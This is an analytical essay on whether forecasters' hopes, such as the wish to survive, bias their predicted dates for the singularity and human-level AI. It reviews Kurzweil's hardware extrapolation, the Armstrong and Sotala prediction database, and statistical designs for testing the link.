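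Kurzweil also has a good reply to the charge of wishful thinking, which is that he published the trend his dates rest on. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he extrapolated the amount of computing that $1,000 could buy. He put the human brain at about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, so ten billion brains come to 10²⁶. By the mid-2040s, he expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second on its own. If the world spent a trillion dollars on computing that year, it would buy a billion times as much:

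(10¹² ÷ 10³) × 10²⁶ = 10⁹ × 10²⁶

The new machines would then have a billion times the capacity of all human brains, and Kurzweil set the singularity at that point.

Anyone can repeat this calculation and look for places where a wish might have affected it. The threshold of a billion is an obvious candidate, because nothing in the trend requires it. But Kurzweil calculated that a year's new computing would match all human brains as early as the 2030s. He could have called that the singularity and expected to see it in his eighties, instead of choosing a threshold he would reach at 97.

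Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power does not look wishful either. Moravec had estimated ten trillion calculations per second, a thousandth of Kurzweil's figure. On Kurzweil's trend, computing power per dollar grows tenfold about every two and a half years, so using Moravec's estimate would have moved the predicted date for affordable hardware more than seven years earlier.

Wishful thinking can more easily affect a forecast of when computing power will lead to intelligence than a forecast of computing power itself. Kurzweil expected $1,000 of hardware to match a brain by around 2020, and allowed until 2029 for researchers to learn enough about the brain to write the software. He based those nine years on his judgement of how hard the remaining science would be, not on the hardware trend. Because he hoped to live to see that science completed, he might well have judged it easier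 than he otherwise would have.

Some of the other changes Kurzweil predicts would come too late to do him much good. *The Transhuman Singularity*, an essay on the site Writings by Ray Kurzweil, cites his expectation that the term "life expectancy" would stop making sense for intelligent beings between 2072 and 2099, when he would be at least 124. More recently, according to Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia*, he has expected people to rebuild their bodies and brains in the 2040s and 2050s, when he would be at least 92. He needs earlier, more modest medical advances to live that long, so his wish to survive should have the most influence on his forecasts of those advances.

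Moravec is a useful comparison with Kurzweil because he also extrapolated computing power and expected machines to match people around 2030 or a little later. But the two were born in the same year, so their agreement could come from their shared method or from a wish to see the event in their lifetimes. A forecast by a 25-year-old using the same method would help separate these explanations. If the method produces the date, she should also arrive at about 2030, but if the wish does, she could choose a later date and still expect to live to see it.

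### A world after one's own death

Kelly offers another explanation for the weak version of the law, one that doesn't involve hope. He thinks technology now changes life so quickly that people cannot picture the world after they die, so each person has what he calls a "personal mini-singularity" at death. Their forecasts describe a future they can imagine in some detail, which tends to fall within their own lifetime.

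Kelly's own examples fit this explanation better than they fit the wish to survive. He noticed that people expected several large changes at about 2040: the singularity (on average), China's economy overtaking America's, and the world's population peaking. He connected the date with the deaths of the baby boomers, whom he described as born about 1950 with a life expectancy of about 80. That gives 2030, though boomers born later would live until 2040 or beyond. A peak in population would not help anyone escape death, so if such forecasts really do cluster within a generation's lifetime, something other than the wish to survive must be responsible. It could be a limit on imagination or a liking for round numbers a few decades away.

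The limit cannot be strict. United Nations demographers now expect the world's population to peak in the 2080s, when many of these demographers will be dead. They can forecast that far ahead because they project birth and death rates and do not need to picture daily life in 2085. Kelly's explanation is more plausible for someone who predicts the singularity by imagining what it would be like.

The two explanations also imply different patterns in the data. If forecasters have trouble imagining the world after their own death, they should avoid later dates for unwelcome technologies as well as welcome ones, and people with no interest in living longer should do the same. But this would give them no reason to choose dates just before their death. If predictions from people of widely different ages clustered just before each person's expected death, that would be much better evidence for the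 wish to survive. Looking for such a cluster requires more predictions than Kelly had, with the date and the predictor's age recorded for each. Researchers later assembled such a database for AI.

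## A database of AI predictions tested against lifespan, age and profession

The Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to build the database that Kelly lacked. They searched for statements about the future of AI made since 1950 and found 257, of which 95 gave some idea of when human-level AI would arrive. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used those 95 to test whether forecasters expect AI to arrive just before their own deaths.

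### Turning statements into years

Few of the forecasters had named a year with a 50% chance of AI, so Stuart Armstrong assigned each prediction a single year. He used the 50% year if there was one, the midpoint of a range (rounded down), or the median expert's answer if an entry summarised a survey. Some forecasters had dated only partial AI or superintelligent AI. He did not adjust those dates, because the list had about as many of one kind as of the other.

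Phrases such as "within thirty years" needed a judgement call, because they could describe either a range or an end date. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that under Armstrong's rules, AI "in about 100 years" counts as 100 years away, but AI "within about 100 years" may count as only 50 years away, though the two speakers probably meant much the same thing. Armstrong published the spreadsheet and encouraged others to choose their own years for the predictions. In *AI timeline prediction data*, the post that released it, he asked them to settle their criteria in advance and to work from a copy without his estimates. He also noted that one of the 95 predictions was his own, made in 2007, which put AI in 2207, a date he no longer stood by.

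AI Impacts reread the statements using a different rule. It recorded the earliest year by which each person implied that AI was more likely than not, and the latest year at which they implied it was less likely than not. It also cut the list to 65 predictions by removing survey summaries, duplicates, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and statements that were not really about general AI, and it added a few predictions the original search had missed. The median changed little. It was 2030 by Armstrong's reading, both before and after the cuts, and 2037 and 2033 by AI Impacts' two measures.

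A more serious problem is that the forecasters were not all predicting the same event. Grace notes in *Update on all the AI predictions* (2015) that some meant a nearly perfect replica of a person, while others meant software that could undercut a human worker without resembling one. Such differences add scatter to the predicted dates, which makes any real link with age or lifespan harder to see.

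### Predicted year minus year of death

Armstrong and Sotala subtracted each forecaster's expected year of death from the year they predicted AI would arrive. For Vera, who predicts 2055 and expects to live until 2061, the difference would be −6. If the strong version of the Maes-Garreau law were true, most differences would be close to zero. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's lifespan for 55 predictions, and 12 of the differences (22%) were within five years of zero. They concluded that the data did not support the law.

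Other counts had appeared on the forum LessWrong that August, in a post by Armstrong (2012), *AI timeline predictions*, and in Kaj Sotala's comments below it. They differ because Sotala kept changing which predictions he included. He assumed that everyone would live to 80, or to their current age if they were already older than that. His first count covered 65 predictions, of which 31 had dates before the forecaster's expected death. Several people had made more than one prediction, so he kept only the earliest from each. That left 46 predictions, of which 19 had dates before the forecaster's expected death.

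Sotala had 37 first predictions for which he knew the predictor's age and could therefore compare the predicted date with the predictor's expected death. Six of them (16%) fell within five years of that death. The paper's figure of 55 probably includes repeat predictions. The number of people falls from 46 to 37, and if the nine who dropped out had made ten predictions between them, the number of predictions would fall from 65 to 55.

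The first two counts are slightly biased against the weak version of the law, which says only that most predicted dates fall within the forecaster's lifetime. When Sotala did not know a forecaster's age, he included the prediction only if its date was so distant that the forecaster would obviously be dead by then. Forecasters of unknown age could therefore only count against the law. Of the 37 dates, 16 fell before the forecaster's expected death, two in the same year and 19 after it.

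As with the famous forecasters, the result depends heavily on the assumed age of death. If Sotala had assumed that everyone lives to 100, as Kelly did, about 27 of the 37 dates (73%) would have fallen within the forecaster's lifetime. Maes used the seventieth birthday. Eight of the 37 dates (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's seventieth birthday, whereas Brooks remembered that all of Maes's did.

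### How many would match by chance

Armstrong and Sotala did not say how many predictions would fall near the forecaster's death if forecasters were not thinking about death. The best way to estimate this is to pair each prediction with a randomly chosen person's age, repeat this many times, and count the matches. A forum reader suggested a version of this test for the share of predicted dates that fall within the forecaster's lifetime. Sotala replied that the result looked roughly like chance but gave no figure.

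Sotala posted the 37 differences without the ages. They are not enough for a reshuffle, but they can show whether predicted dates cluster around the year of death. They are grouped below in bands of 11 years, the width of the band from −5 to 5.

| Predicted year minus expected year of death | Number of forecasters |
|---|---|
| −49 to −39 | 3 |
| −38 to −28 | 1 |
| −27 to −17 | 4 |
| −16 to −6 | 7 |
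| −5 to 5 | 6 |
| 6 to 16 | 4 |
| 17 to 27 | 2 |
| 28 to 38 | 2 |
| 39 or more | 8 |

The middle band holds six forecasters and the bands on either side hold seven and four, an average of 5.5, so six is about what one would expect if predictions did not cluster around the expected year of death. The wish to survive might also affect only some predictions, moving dates that would otherwise fall shortly after the forecaster's expected death to shortly before it, as it did for Vera. That should leave a surplus of dates shortly before the expected death and a shortage shortly after, but the numbers were nearly equal, with ten in the twenty years before and nine in the twenty years after.

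For the paper's 55 predictions, a rough calculation has to do. Suppose the forecasters were evenly spread between the ages of 30 and 69 and all expected to live to 80, so that they had between 11 and 50 years left. A person who predicts AI in 20 years will land within five years of their own death if they have 15 to 25 years left. That is true at 11 of the 40 possible ages, or 27.5%. The same chance applies to any prediction between 16 and 45 years ahead. For predictions 6 to 15 or 46 to 55 years ahead, it averages half as much, and for anything sooner or later it is zero. If 60% of predictions are in the first group, 20% in the second and 20% in the third, which roughly fits the spread Armstrong described, the share that match by chance is

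0.6 × 27.5% + 0.2 × 13.75% ≈ 19%

That comes to between 10 and 11 of the 55 predictions, and Armstrong and Sotala found 12. Other reasonable spreads of ages change the result by only a few points.

The strong version therefore fails as a description of forecasters in general, though it could still be true of a few of them. With 55 predictions, the 95% confidence interval around 22% runs from about 13% to 34%, and accounting for people who appear more than once would widen it. If the true figure were 34%, nearly a fifth of forecasters could be predicting the year of their own death while the rest ignored theirs.

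### Age and years to AI

AI Impacts ran a second test on its edited list, this time without having to choose an age of death. It correlated the forecasters' ages with the number of years they thought AI would take. The correlation was −0.017, which is practically zero on a scale from −1, when one quantity falls in a straight line as the other rises, to 1, when they rise together in a straight line.

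If everyone predicted AI for the year they turned 80, the strong version would give

years to AI = 80 − age

If everyone predicted that AI would arrive when they turned 80, a 30-year-old would say 50 years and a 60-year-old would say 20, and the correlation between age and predicted wait would be exactly −1. It would be the same if the age were 70 or 100. It would also be the same if forecasters thought AI would need ten years to produce medicine that could save them, because everyone's answer would be ten years shorter.

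Real forecasters would not match their deaths exactly. If their ages have a standard deviation of 12 years and their predictions miss the year of death by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5, the correlation becomes

−12 / √(12² + 5²) = −12/13 ≈ −0.92

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) reports that the predicted dates before 2100 had a standard deviation of 26 years. Even if people's predictions missed their own deaths by that much, the correlation would be about −0.42. AI Impacts does not give a margin of error, but if it had ages for all 65 predictions, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly −0.26 to 0.23, which excludes −0.42.

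That interval is probably too reassuring. An ordinary correlation gives a lot of weight to extreme values, and Sotala's list includes a date 184 years after its author's expected death. A few such values could hide a modest link among the other forecasters. Ranking the dates and correlating the ranks would have been safer.

AI Impacts allows that some other effect of age could also be hiding the effect of the wish to survive. Many older AI researchers may have become more cautious after living through the 1980s, when enthusiasm for the field collapsed. That caution could have led them to predict later dates, offsetting a fear of death that led them to predict earlier ones. An almost exact offset would be quite a coincidence, but a partial one seems possible.

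Another objection is that the database covers human-level AI, which, unlike uploading, does not itself save anyone from death. Many of the forecasters may never have connected AI with their own survival. If only a minority did, their wishes would barely affect the correlation for the whole group. A fairer test would look for the pattern only among forecasters who said they expected AI to keep them alive. Until someone runs that test, Maes's result for uploading and the database's result for AI can both be right.

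### Always about twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala did find that predictions clustered at a fixed distance from the present, with 34 of the 95 (36%) putting AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had failed by 2012 showed much the same pattern.

This helps to explain the near-zero correlation. If people of every age say "about twenty years", older forecasters do not give shorter times than younger ones. A few predictions will still match the year the forecaster expects to die by chance, as when a 60-year-old who expects to live to 80 says "twenty years".

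Armstrong and Sotala describe a common explanation for the cluster, that predicting AI in twenty years is convenient for a forecaster's career. The 20-year forecast makes the work sound important now, but nobody can show that it was wrong until the forecaster has retired or moved on. This motive would affect what people say in public, but not necessarily what they privately expect.

Wishful thinking could also produce the cluster around twenty years. Most working adults can expect to be alive in twenty years, so a 35-year-old and a 55-year-old who hope to see AI could both choose that date. People who want AI for the good it would do might also converge on the earliest date that seemed respectable. Neither lifespan test would detect this, because moving everyone's date by the same number of years creates no correlation with age.

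The similarity to failed predictions is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. A prediction of AI by 2050 could not have failed by 2012, so the failed predictions must be short-range ones. Armstrong replies that almost nobody before the 1990s gave a date more than fifty years away, and that people who thought AI was very distant tended to call it impossible. But "impossible" has no date, so the comparison leaves out these early sceptics.

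### The column that did not record expertise

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known result was that experts' predictions were no different from non-experts'. They reported that 21 of 62 experts and 13 of 33 non-experts predicted AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, and they took the similarity as a sign that expertise added nothing. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the claim in 2014.

It came from a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for whether a person was an expert. It did have a column for whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", which seems to have meant either an expert's unexplained intuition or a non-expert's appeal to what experts thought. Exactly 62 predictions carried that label, the same as the number of supposed experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed they had made a mistake.

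The "non-experts" therefore included AI researchers who had given reasons for their dates. Rodney Brooks, I. J. Good, Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber each appeared in both groups, because they had given reasons on some occasions and not on others. Grace found only about ten entries that were obviously in the wrong group, so the label was related to expertise. But comparing groups that contain the same people cannot show whether experts differ from non-experts. The lifespan test is unaffected because it used ages, not this column.

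### Researchers who work on general AI

AI Impacts had already compared professions differently, dividing the forecasters into people working on artificial general intelligence, other AI researchers, futurists and everyone else. *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* (Grace, 2015) describes the sorting as quick, imprecise and based mostly on a colleague's knowledge of the people. After Grace reported the spreadsheet error, Armstrong re-examined the cluster using the same four groups, this time counting predictions between 10 and 25 years ahead.

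| Group | Predictions since 2000 | Median year | Share expecting AI in 10 to 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 54% |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 | 47% |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 13% |

The shares in the last column seem to include predictions from before 2000, and they are based on very few people. The 13% is probably one person out of eight. Still, the cluster appears to come largely from AGI researchers and futurists, the two groups with the earliest medians.

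The median AGI researcher expected human-level AI 18 years sooner than the median researcher elsewhere in AI, and about 85% of AGI researchers gave an earlier date than the median for the other group. If the two groups held the same views, samples of 13 and 16 would produce a difference this lopsided in the same direction about 4% of the time. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* reports that the gap was only about five years between the most optimistic members of each group, but at least sixty between the least optimistic. The forecasters made these predictions over 12 years or more. AI Impacts did not check whether the AGI researchers tended to make theirs earlier in that period, which could account for some of the gap.

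Selection bias could create a gap like this without anyone being wishful. Suppose a hundred equally well-informed students have forecasts spread evenly from 2020 to 2080. Those who expect human-level AI before 2050 decide to work on it, and the others go into other areas of AI. The median forecast will be 2035 in the first group and 2065 in the second, although nobody has changed their mind. Grace finds it hard to imagine that none of the real gap arose this way.

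Expertise could have the same effect. AGI researchers build general systems and may notice progress before their colleagues do, in which case their dates are the most trustworthy. Other AI researchers would learn of the progress later and the public later still, which fits the order of the medians except for the futurists.

Wishful thinking is a third possibility. Someone who has built a career on general AI has reason to want it to succeed while they can still take part, and may read ambiguous evidence as a sign that it will. The planning fallacy would produce similar predictions, since AGI researchers are estimating how long their own project will take.

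Grace considered whether the full spread of dates could separate some of these explanations. If AGI researchers suffered from the planning fallacy, their forecast times might match those of other AI researchers, all shortened by the same fraction. If selection explained the difference, their dates should resemble the early part of the other group's range. If expertise explained it, they might agree more closely with one another. With so few forecasters, all of these patterns fitted the data about equally well. If human-level AI arrived in the early 2030s, that would support the expertise explanation but would not rule out the others, because a wishful forecast can also be right.

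The explanations can also work together. A teenager who longs for intelligent machines may persuade herself that they are close, and then become an AGI researcher because she thinks so. The field would have gained an early forecaster through selection, but her forecast would have come from a wish. To help separate the explanations, researchers would need to record people's forecasts before they chose a speciality and again some years later. If those who became AGI researchers had already given early dates, that would point to selection, though a wish could still have produced those dates. If their dates moved earlier after they joined the field, that would point to expertise or to attachment to the work.

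### Who makes predictions in public

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* explains why the gap matters even if each researcher is being reasonable. AGI researchers were a small part of the AI field but had made 13 of the 41 public predictions since 2000. Because they are overrepresented, the median public prediction will be too early, possibly by decades.

AI Impacts argues that the differences between groups' predictions set a rough upper limit on this bias. The limit is about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more decades between AI researchers and other people. It applies only to biases that the groups do not share, because if hope made every group's predicted dates ten years earlier, the gaps between them would stay the same.

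People also choose whether to make a public prediction, and someone who thinks AI is a century away has less reason to write a book about it. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people. The survey medians were later by about a decade in about half the comparisons and roughly the same in the others. For example, most of the computer scientists in a survey that the AI researcher Donald Michie published in 1973 seem to have thought that human-level AI would take more than forty years, while the database's six public predictions from before 1980 all put it less than thirty years away. Under Armstrong's rules, the whole survey had counted as a single prediction.

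This selection makes the database a poor guide to what AI researchers as a whole believed. It matters less for the lifespan tests, because forecasters who spoke up out of excitement should, if anything, have been more prone to wishful thinking than their quieter colleagues, yet their predicted dates still did not follow their ages. The lifespan tests don't measure what forecasters hoped AI would do for everyone else. Profession is a poor guide to those hopes, since some people work on general AI because they want it and others because they fear it.

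## How to test whether hopes and predicted dates go together

The simplest way to learn about those hopes is to ask forecasters. On its page about the Maes-Garreau law, AI Impacts proposed checking whether people who believe that human-level AI will be good for society also believe that it will come soon. This would test the role of hope for a good future without requiring anyone to estimate when a forecaster will die. The proposal is one sentence long, so anyone running the test would have to work out the details.

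### From two answers to one correlation

Each forecaster has to predict a date and a social value, meaning how good or bad the technology will be for society. The two questions should be separate, because "optimistic about AI" can mean expecting it soon or expecting it to go well. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports the answers of 35 people who filled in a short form at a conference. Respondents gave the years by which they thought human-level AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, with "never" as an option. They then divided their probability among five kinds of consequence, from extremely good to extremely bad.

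Researchers should ask people to assume that human-level AI will exist at some point when asking how good or bad its effects would be, as Müller and Bostrom (2016) did in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Otherwise, people who think it will never arrive may answer that it will make no difference. Late dates would then correlate with neutral ratings for a reason unrelated to hope.

The date question should ask for the forecaster's own view. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that instead asked experts for the probability that most of their panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and then for the year they expected this agreement if it happened. An expert could think that AGI will arrive in 2035 but that her colleagues will argue about it until 2045. Asking for the year only if agreement happens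 also makes the dates look earlier. The median answers were an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 and, given agreement, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Someone who gave those answers would put the overall chance at 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so her 50% year would be about 2057 instead of 2050.

To turn the value answers into one number, a researcher can give each outcome a weight:

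value = 2 × P(extremely good) + P(good) − P(bad) − 2 × P(extremely bad)

A forecaster who answers 20% extremely good, 40% good, 20% neutral, 10% bad and 10% extremely bad scores 0.5. But extremely bad outcomes include human extinction, which many people would consider far more than twice as bad as a merely bad outcome. With a weight of −10 instead of −2, the same answers score −0.3. The choice of weight would matter for many real respondents, since Grace and colleagues found that nearly half of the AI researchers who thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. A researcher should therefore choose the weights before seeing any dates, then check whether other reasonable weights change the result.

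A single score also fails to distinguish a person who is certain that AI will be neutral from one who expects either paradise or catastrophe with equal probability, since both score zero. Many of Sandberg and Bostrom's respondents gave a lot of weight to both extremes. It would make sense to also correlate dates with the probability respondents gave to an extremely good outcome.

The correlation should use ranks instead of the raw number of years, because a few enormous answers like those Adamczewski found in the 2023 survey would dominate an ordinary correlation. A rank correlation uses only the order of the answers, so "never" can simply go last. Here is how it would work for five invented forecasters:

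| Forecaster | Years to human-level AI | Value score | Date rank (1 = soonest) | Value rank (1 = worst) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 0.4 | 1 | 3 |
| Ben | 15 | 1.2 | 2 | 5 |
| Chloe | 30 | 0.1 | 3 | 2 |
| Dev | 80 | 0.7 | 4 | 4 |
| Eve | Never | −0.6 | 5 | 1 |

The differences between each person's two ranks are 2, 3, 1, 0 and 4, and their squares add up to 30. For n people without ties, the rank correlation is

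1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 180/120 = −0.5

The minus sign means that people who expect more good tend to expect AI sooner, which is the pattern wishful thinking would produce. If Dev had written 8,000 years instead of 80, the correlation would be the same. But if the researcher treated Eve's "never" as a missing answer and dropped her, the correlation among the other four would be zero.

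When several people in a survey answer "never", each should get the average of the last places in the ranking. Two of Sandberg and Bostrom's 35 respondents thought human-level AI was impossible. Three more put the chance of it ever arriving at between 50% and 90%, so they had a 50% year but no 90% year. But a blank answer could stand for any date, so a researcher has to treat it as missing.

If a survey asks for dates in two forms, as Grace and colleagues' survey did, it is safer to rank the respondents to each form separately, calculate a correlation for each group and average the two.

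### Comparing people or comparing technologies

A researcher can also compare one panel's forecasts of different technologies, rather than different people's forecasts of the same technology. The panel would rate how desirable each of fifty developments would be and predict when each will happen. The researcher would then check whether the panel expects the more desirable ones sooner. Delphi surveys, in which experts judge statements about the future, usually over several rounds, often collect suitable data.

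Each design has its own confounders. Comparing different people's forecasts of the same technology holds its difficulty constant, but the people may differ in knowledge and temperament. Having one panel forecast many technologies avoids that problem, but the technologies vary in difficulty. A cure for ageing would be more welcome than a slightly better battery, but it is also much harder to develop, so even an unbiased panel would expect it later. But governments and companies spend more on things that people want, which is a good reason to expect some desirable technologies early.

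The two designs can give opposite results for the same panel. Every member might expect the battery before the cure for ageing, while those who most want the cure expect it earlier than their colleagues do.

A survey that asks several people about several technologies can combine comparisons between people with comparisons between technologies. Suppose Vera and Omar agree about how good fusion power would be, but Vera expects much more good from human-level AI than Omar does. Vera predicts fusion in 30 years and AI in 15. Omar predicts fusion in 40 years and AI in 35. Vera's date for fusion is ten years earlier than Omar's although they value it equally, so she may just expect technology to move faster. Her date for AI is 20 years earlier than his, and the additional ten years coincide with her higher hopes for AI.

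The gap remains if Vera's outlook shortens every wait by the same fraction instead of the same number of years. Her predicted wait for fusion is three quarters of Omar's, and three quarters of his predicted wait for AI is about 26 years, which is 11 more than she predicted. Wishful thinking is only one possible explanation, because Vera may know more than Omar about AI but not about fusion.

### Optimism about technology in general

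When a survey asks about only one technology, a tendency to expect all technology early can produce a link between hopes and predicted dates. An optimist may expect inventions both to arrive quickly and to turn out well, without either belief causing the other. In its discussion of selection bias, AI Impacts lists general optimism as an influence on people's dates that is somewhat independent of what they know about AI.

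Suppose general optimism has a correlation of −0.5 with years to AI and +0.5 with predicted value, and nothing else connects dates with values. The correlation between dates and values is then the product of the two:

−0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25

People who expect more good from AI would also expect it sooner, with no wishful thinking at all. To correct for this, a researcher who has measured optimism can calculate a partial correlation. This means subtracting from each person's date and value whatever their optimism would predict, then correlating what is left. In a formula, where r is a correlation and the letters stand for years, value and optimism:

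partial r = (r_YV − r_YO × r_VO) / √((1 − r_YO²) × (1 − r_VO²))

Here the partial correlation is (−0.25 + 0.25) / 0.75 = 0, so the whole link between dates and values came from optimism. If the survey had found a correlation of −0.40 between dates and values, the partial correlation would have been −0.15 / 0.75 = −0.2. Optimism could not account for the remaining correlation, though another confounder might.

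The correction works fully only if the measure of optimism is accurate. If half the variation in people's optimism scores is random noise, the scores will correlate with years and value at only about −0.35 and +0.35, and the partial correlation will be −0.14 instead of zero. *A single determinant for the rate of yeast protein evolution* derives the same effect for a problem in genetics, where noise in a measured confounder makes two unrelated quantities appear linked. A bigger survey makes the spurious correlation more likely to pass the usual test of statistical significance. With 1,000 respondents, a correlation of −0.14 would pass more than 99% of the time.

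A survey may also contain several confounders that are related to one another, such as optimism, profession and knowledge of AI. *Correlated Confounding Variables Are Not Easily Controlled for in Large Survey Research* (2025) uses constructed examples to show that such confounders can make an effect look larger than it is. Researchers could check for this by adding the confounders to the analysis one at a time and seeing whether the estimate stops changing. But it can also stop changing because the survey never measured the most important confounder.

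Asking the same people about several unrelated technologies is probably the best way to measure general optimism, because random errors in the answers partly cancel out. But controlling for general optimism can also remove some of the wishful thinking the test is meant to detect. If Vera predicts early dates for fusion, AI and Mars colonies because she longs for all three, her general optimism is itself wishful thinking, and the partial correlation would leave it out. Reporting the correlation both with and without the control would at least show how much the result depends on it.

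### When an early date makes AI look worse

Reverse causation, where the predicted date affects the predicted value, can also hide a real bias. Someone who expects AI soon may expect it to go worse because they think society will have too little time to prepare. This links early dates with low values, which is the opposite of the pattern that wishful thinking produces.

Suppose two groups of researchers have the same evidence about timing and would all predict 2050 if they had no wishes. The hopeful group would give AI in 2050 a value of 1, and the wary group would give it 0. Hope moves the first group's date to 2040. Everyone believes that each lost year of preparation makes the outcome 0.1 points worse, so the hopeful group now reports a value of

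1 − 10 × 0.1 = 0

Both groups report the same value, so a survey would find no link between values and dates, even though wishful thinking has moved half the forecasts by ten years. If each lost year lowered the reported value by 0.15 points, the hopeful group would report −0.5. In the survey, people who expect less good from AI would then expect it sooner, which looks like the opposite of wishful thinking.

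Researchers could avoid this problem by asking how good it would be if human-level AI arrived on fixed dates, such as 2035 and 2050. For 2050, the two groups would answer 1 and 0, which would reveal the link with their predicted dates. The difference between a person's answers for the two dates would also show how much they think preparation time matters.

Reverse causation can also create a false sign of wishful thinking. A person who becomes convinced that AI is five years away might take a job at an AI company, buy its shares, or look for reasons to welcome something she cannot prevent. Her early date would then have caused her high opinion of AI. Asking about fixed dates does not solve this, because she would now give a higher value for every date.

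### Asking people what they want

How good people expect AI to be is a poor measure of how much they want it, even if that expectation is measured perfectly. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 68.3% of researchers thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. When asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 38.4% chose a faster pace than the current one and 34.7% chose a slower one. Many people evidently expect AI to be good without wanting faster progress. A person can also expect AI to be good for humanity but dread what it will do to her own profession.

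*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) came closer to measuring desire. Field asked 111 AI experts when "we should build AGI", with four options: never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, and as fast as possible. This is still a question about policy, and someone might think humanity should wait fifty years but badly want to see AGI before she dies.

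Field's survey also had people rate the claim that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about". These ratings are a weak substitute for predicted dates. People could reject the claim because they expect AGI soon or because they think even distant dangers deserve attention now.

Asking people whether they would like AI to come sooner can also hide wishful thinking, because they compare their wishes with their own forecasts. Suppose two forecasters would both like AI to arrive in 2045 and neither is wishful. One predicts 2035, so she would like it later than she expects. The other predicts 2060, so he would like it sooner. The forecaster who wants AI sooner predicts the later date, which is the opposite of the pattern wishful thinking would produce. In a large survey, this effect could cancel out a real bias.

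Researchers could also use fixed years to measure hopes. They could ask how strongly people would prefer AI in 2035 to AI in 2060, or how disappointed they would be if it had not arrived by 2060. Massey and colleagues did something similar when they asked football fans how badly they wanted their team to win each week.

To test whether the wish to survive is related to predicted dates, researchers could ask people how long they expect to live if medicine improves only at its usual pace, and whether they think human-level AI would extend their lives. Without the assumption about medicine, someone who expects AI to arrive in 2040 and cure ageing might say she will live to 150, and her predicted date would have determined her expected lifespan. With these answers, researchers could run the lifespan test on only the people who think AI would extend their lives.

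### How many people the test needs

A survey that is too small will usually miss a modest link. The standard calculation of sample size, which the *Correlation Test Sample Size Calculator* uses, starts from the correlation r that a researcher wants to be able to detect:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / arctanh r)² + 3

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 comes from a power of 80%, which means that four out of five such surveys would detect the link if it existed. The function arctanh stretches correlations so that their random errors follow a bell curve. It hardly changes small correlations (arctanh 0.2 is 0.203).

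| Correlation to detect | People needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 783 |
| 0.2 | 194 |
| 0.3 | 85 |
| 0.4 | 47 |
| 0.46 | 35 |

The required sample size doesn't depend on whether the correlation is positive or negative. NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator*, from an Indian institute of veterinary epidemiology, recommends the same formula as an approximation for rank correlations, though these need a few per cent more people in practice.

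Even a correlation of −0.2 between hopes and predicted dates could matter a good deal to anyone who relies on the forecasts. In the database of AI predictions, dates before 2100 had a standard deviation of 26 years, so at that correlation, people whose hopes are one standard deviation higher would predict AI about five years earlier on average.

With 35 respondents, Sandberg and Bostrom's survey could reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.46 or more. If a survey of that size found no correlation, the 95% confidence interval would still run from −0.33 to 0.33, so a one-standard-deviation difference in hope could still be moving predicted dates by almost nine years. Field's 111 experts would have been enough to detect a correlation of 0.26. In the much larger survey by Grace and colleagues, 1,714 of the 2,778 respondents answered the date question about high-level machine intelligence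 and about 2,704 answered the value question, so at least 1,640 answered both. That is enough to detect a correlation of 0.07.

Errors in measuring hopes increase the number of people the survey needs. If half the variation in value scores is noise, a true correlation of 0.2 will appear as 0.14, and detecting it will take about 390 people instead of 194.

Testing many correlations at once also makes a real link harder to detect. Sandberg and Bostrom calculated about 120 correlations, of which about six would pass the 5% threshold by chance alone. They therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. At that stricter threshold, a sample of 35 people can reliably reveal only correlations of about 0.65 or stronger. A researcher who commits in advance to testing only the link between hopes and dates can keep the 5% threshold.

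### Following the same people

A single survey can't show whether hopes influence predicted dates or the reverse, however many people it includes. Election surveys have the same problem. *Candidate preferences and expectations of election outcomes* (2012) found that committed supporters of opposing candidates regularly disagreed by 20 to 30% about each candidate's chances. The study links this to the false consensus effect, in which people overestimate how many others share their views, a mistake voters could make without any wishful thinking.

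*Wishful Thinking in the 2008 U.S. Presidential Election* followed uncommitted young voters through four surveys in the month before the election. Their preferences influenced their later expectations, but not the other way around. This held after the researchers accounted for how popular the voters thought each candidate was, which makes false consensus a less likely explanation.

A similar study of AI forecasts could measure each person's desire and predicted wait twice, a year apart, and fit two equations:

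later wait = a + b × earlier wait + c × earlier desire

later desire = d + e × earlier desire + f × earlier wait

If c is negative, people who wanted AI more ended up with earlier dates than people who started with the same date but wanted it less. If f is negative, an early date made people want AI more. Both could be true. General optimism could still produce a negative c, because optimists may read the year's news as a sign of faster progress. The study would therefore again need forecasts of other technologies for comparison.

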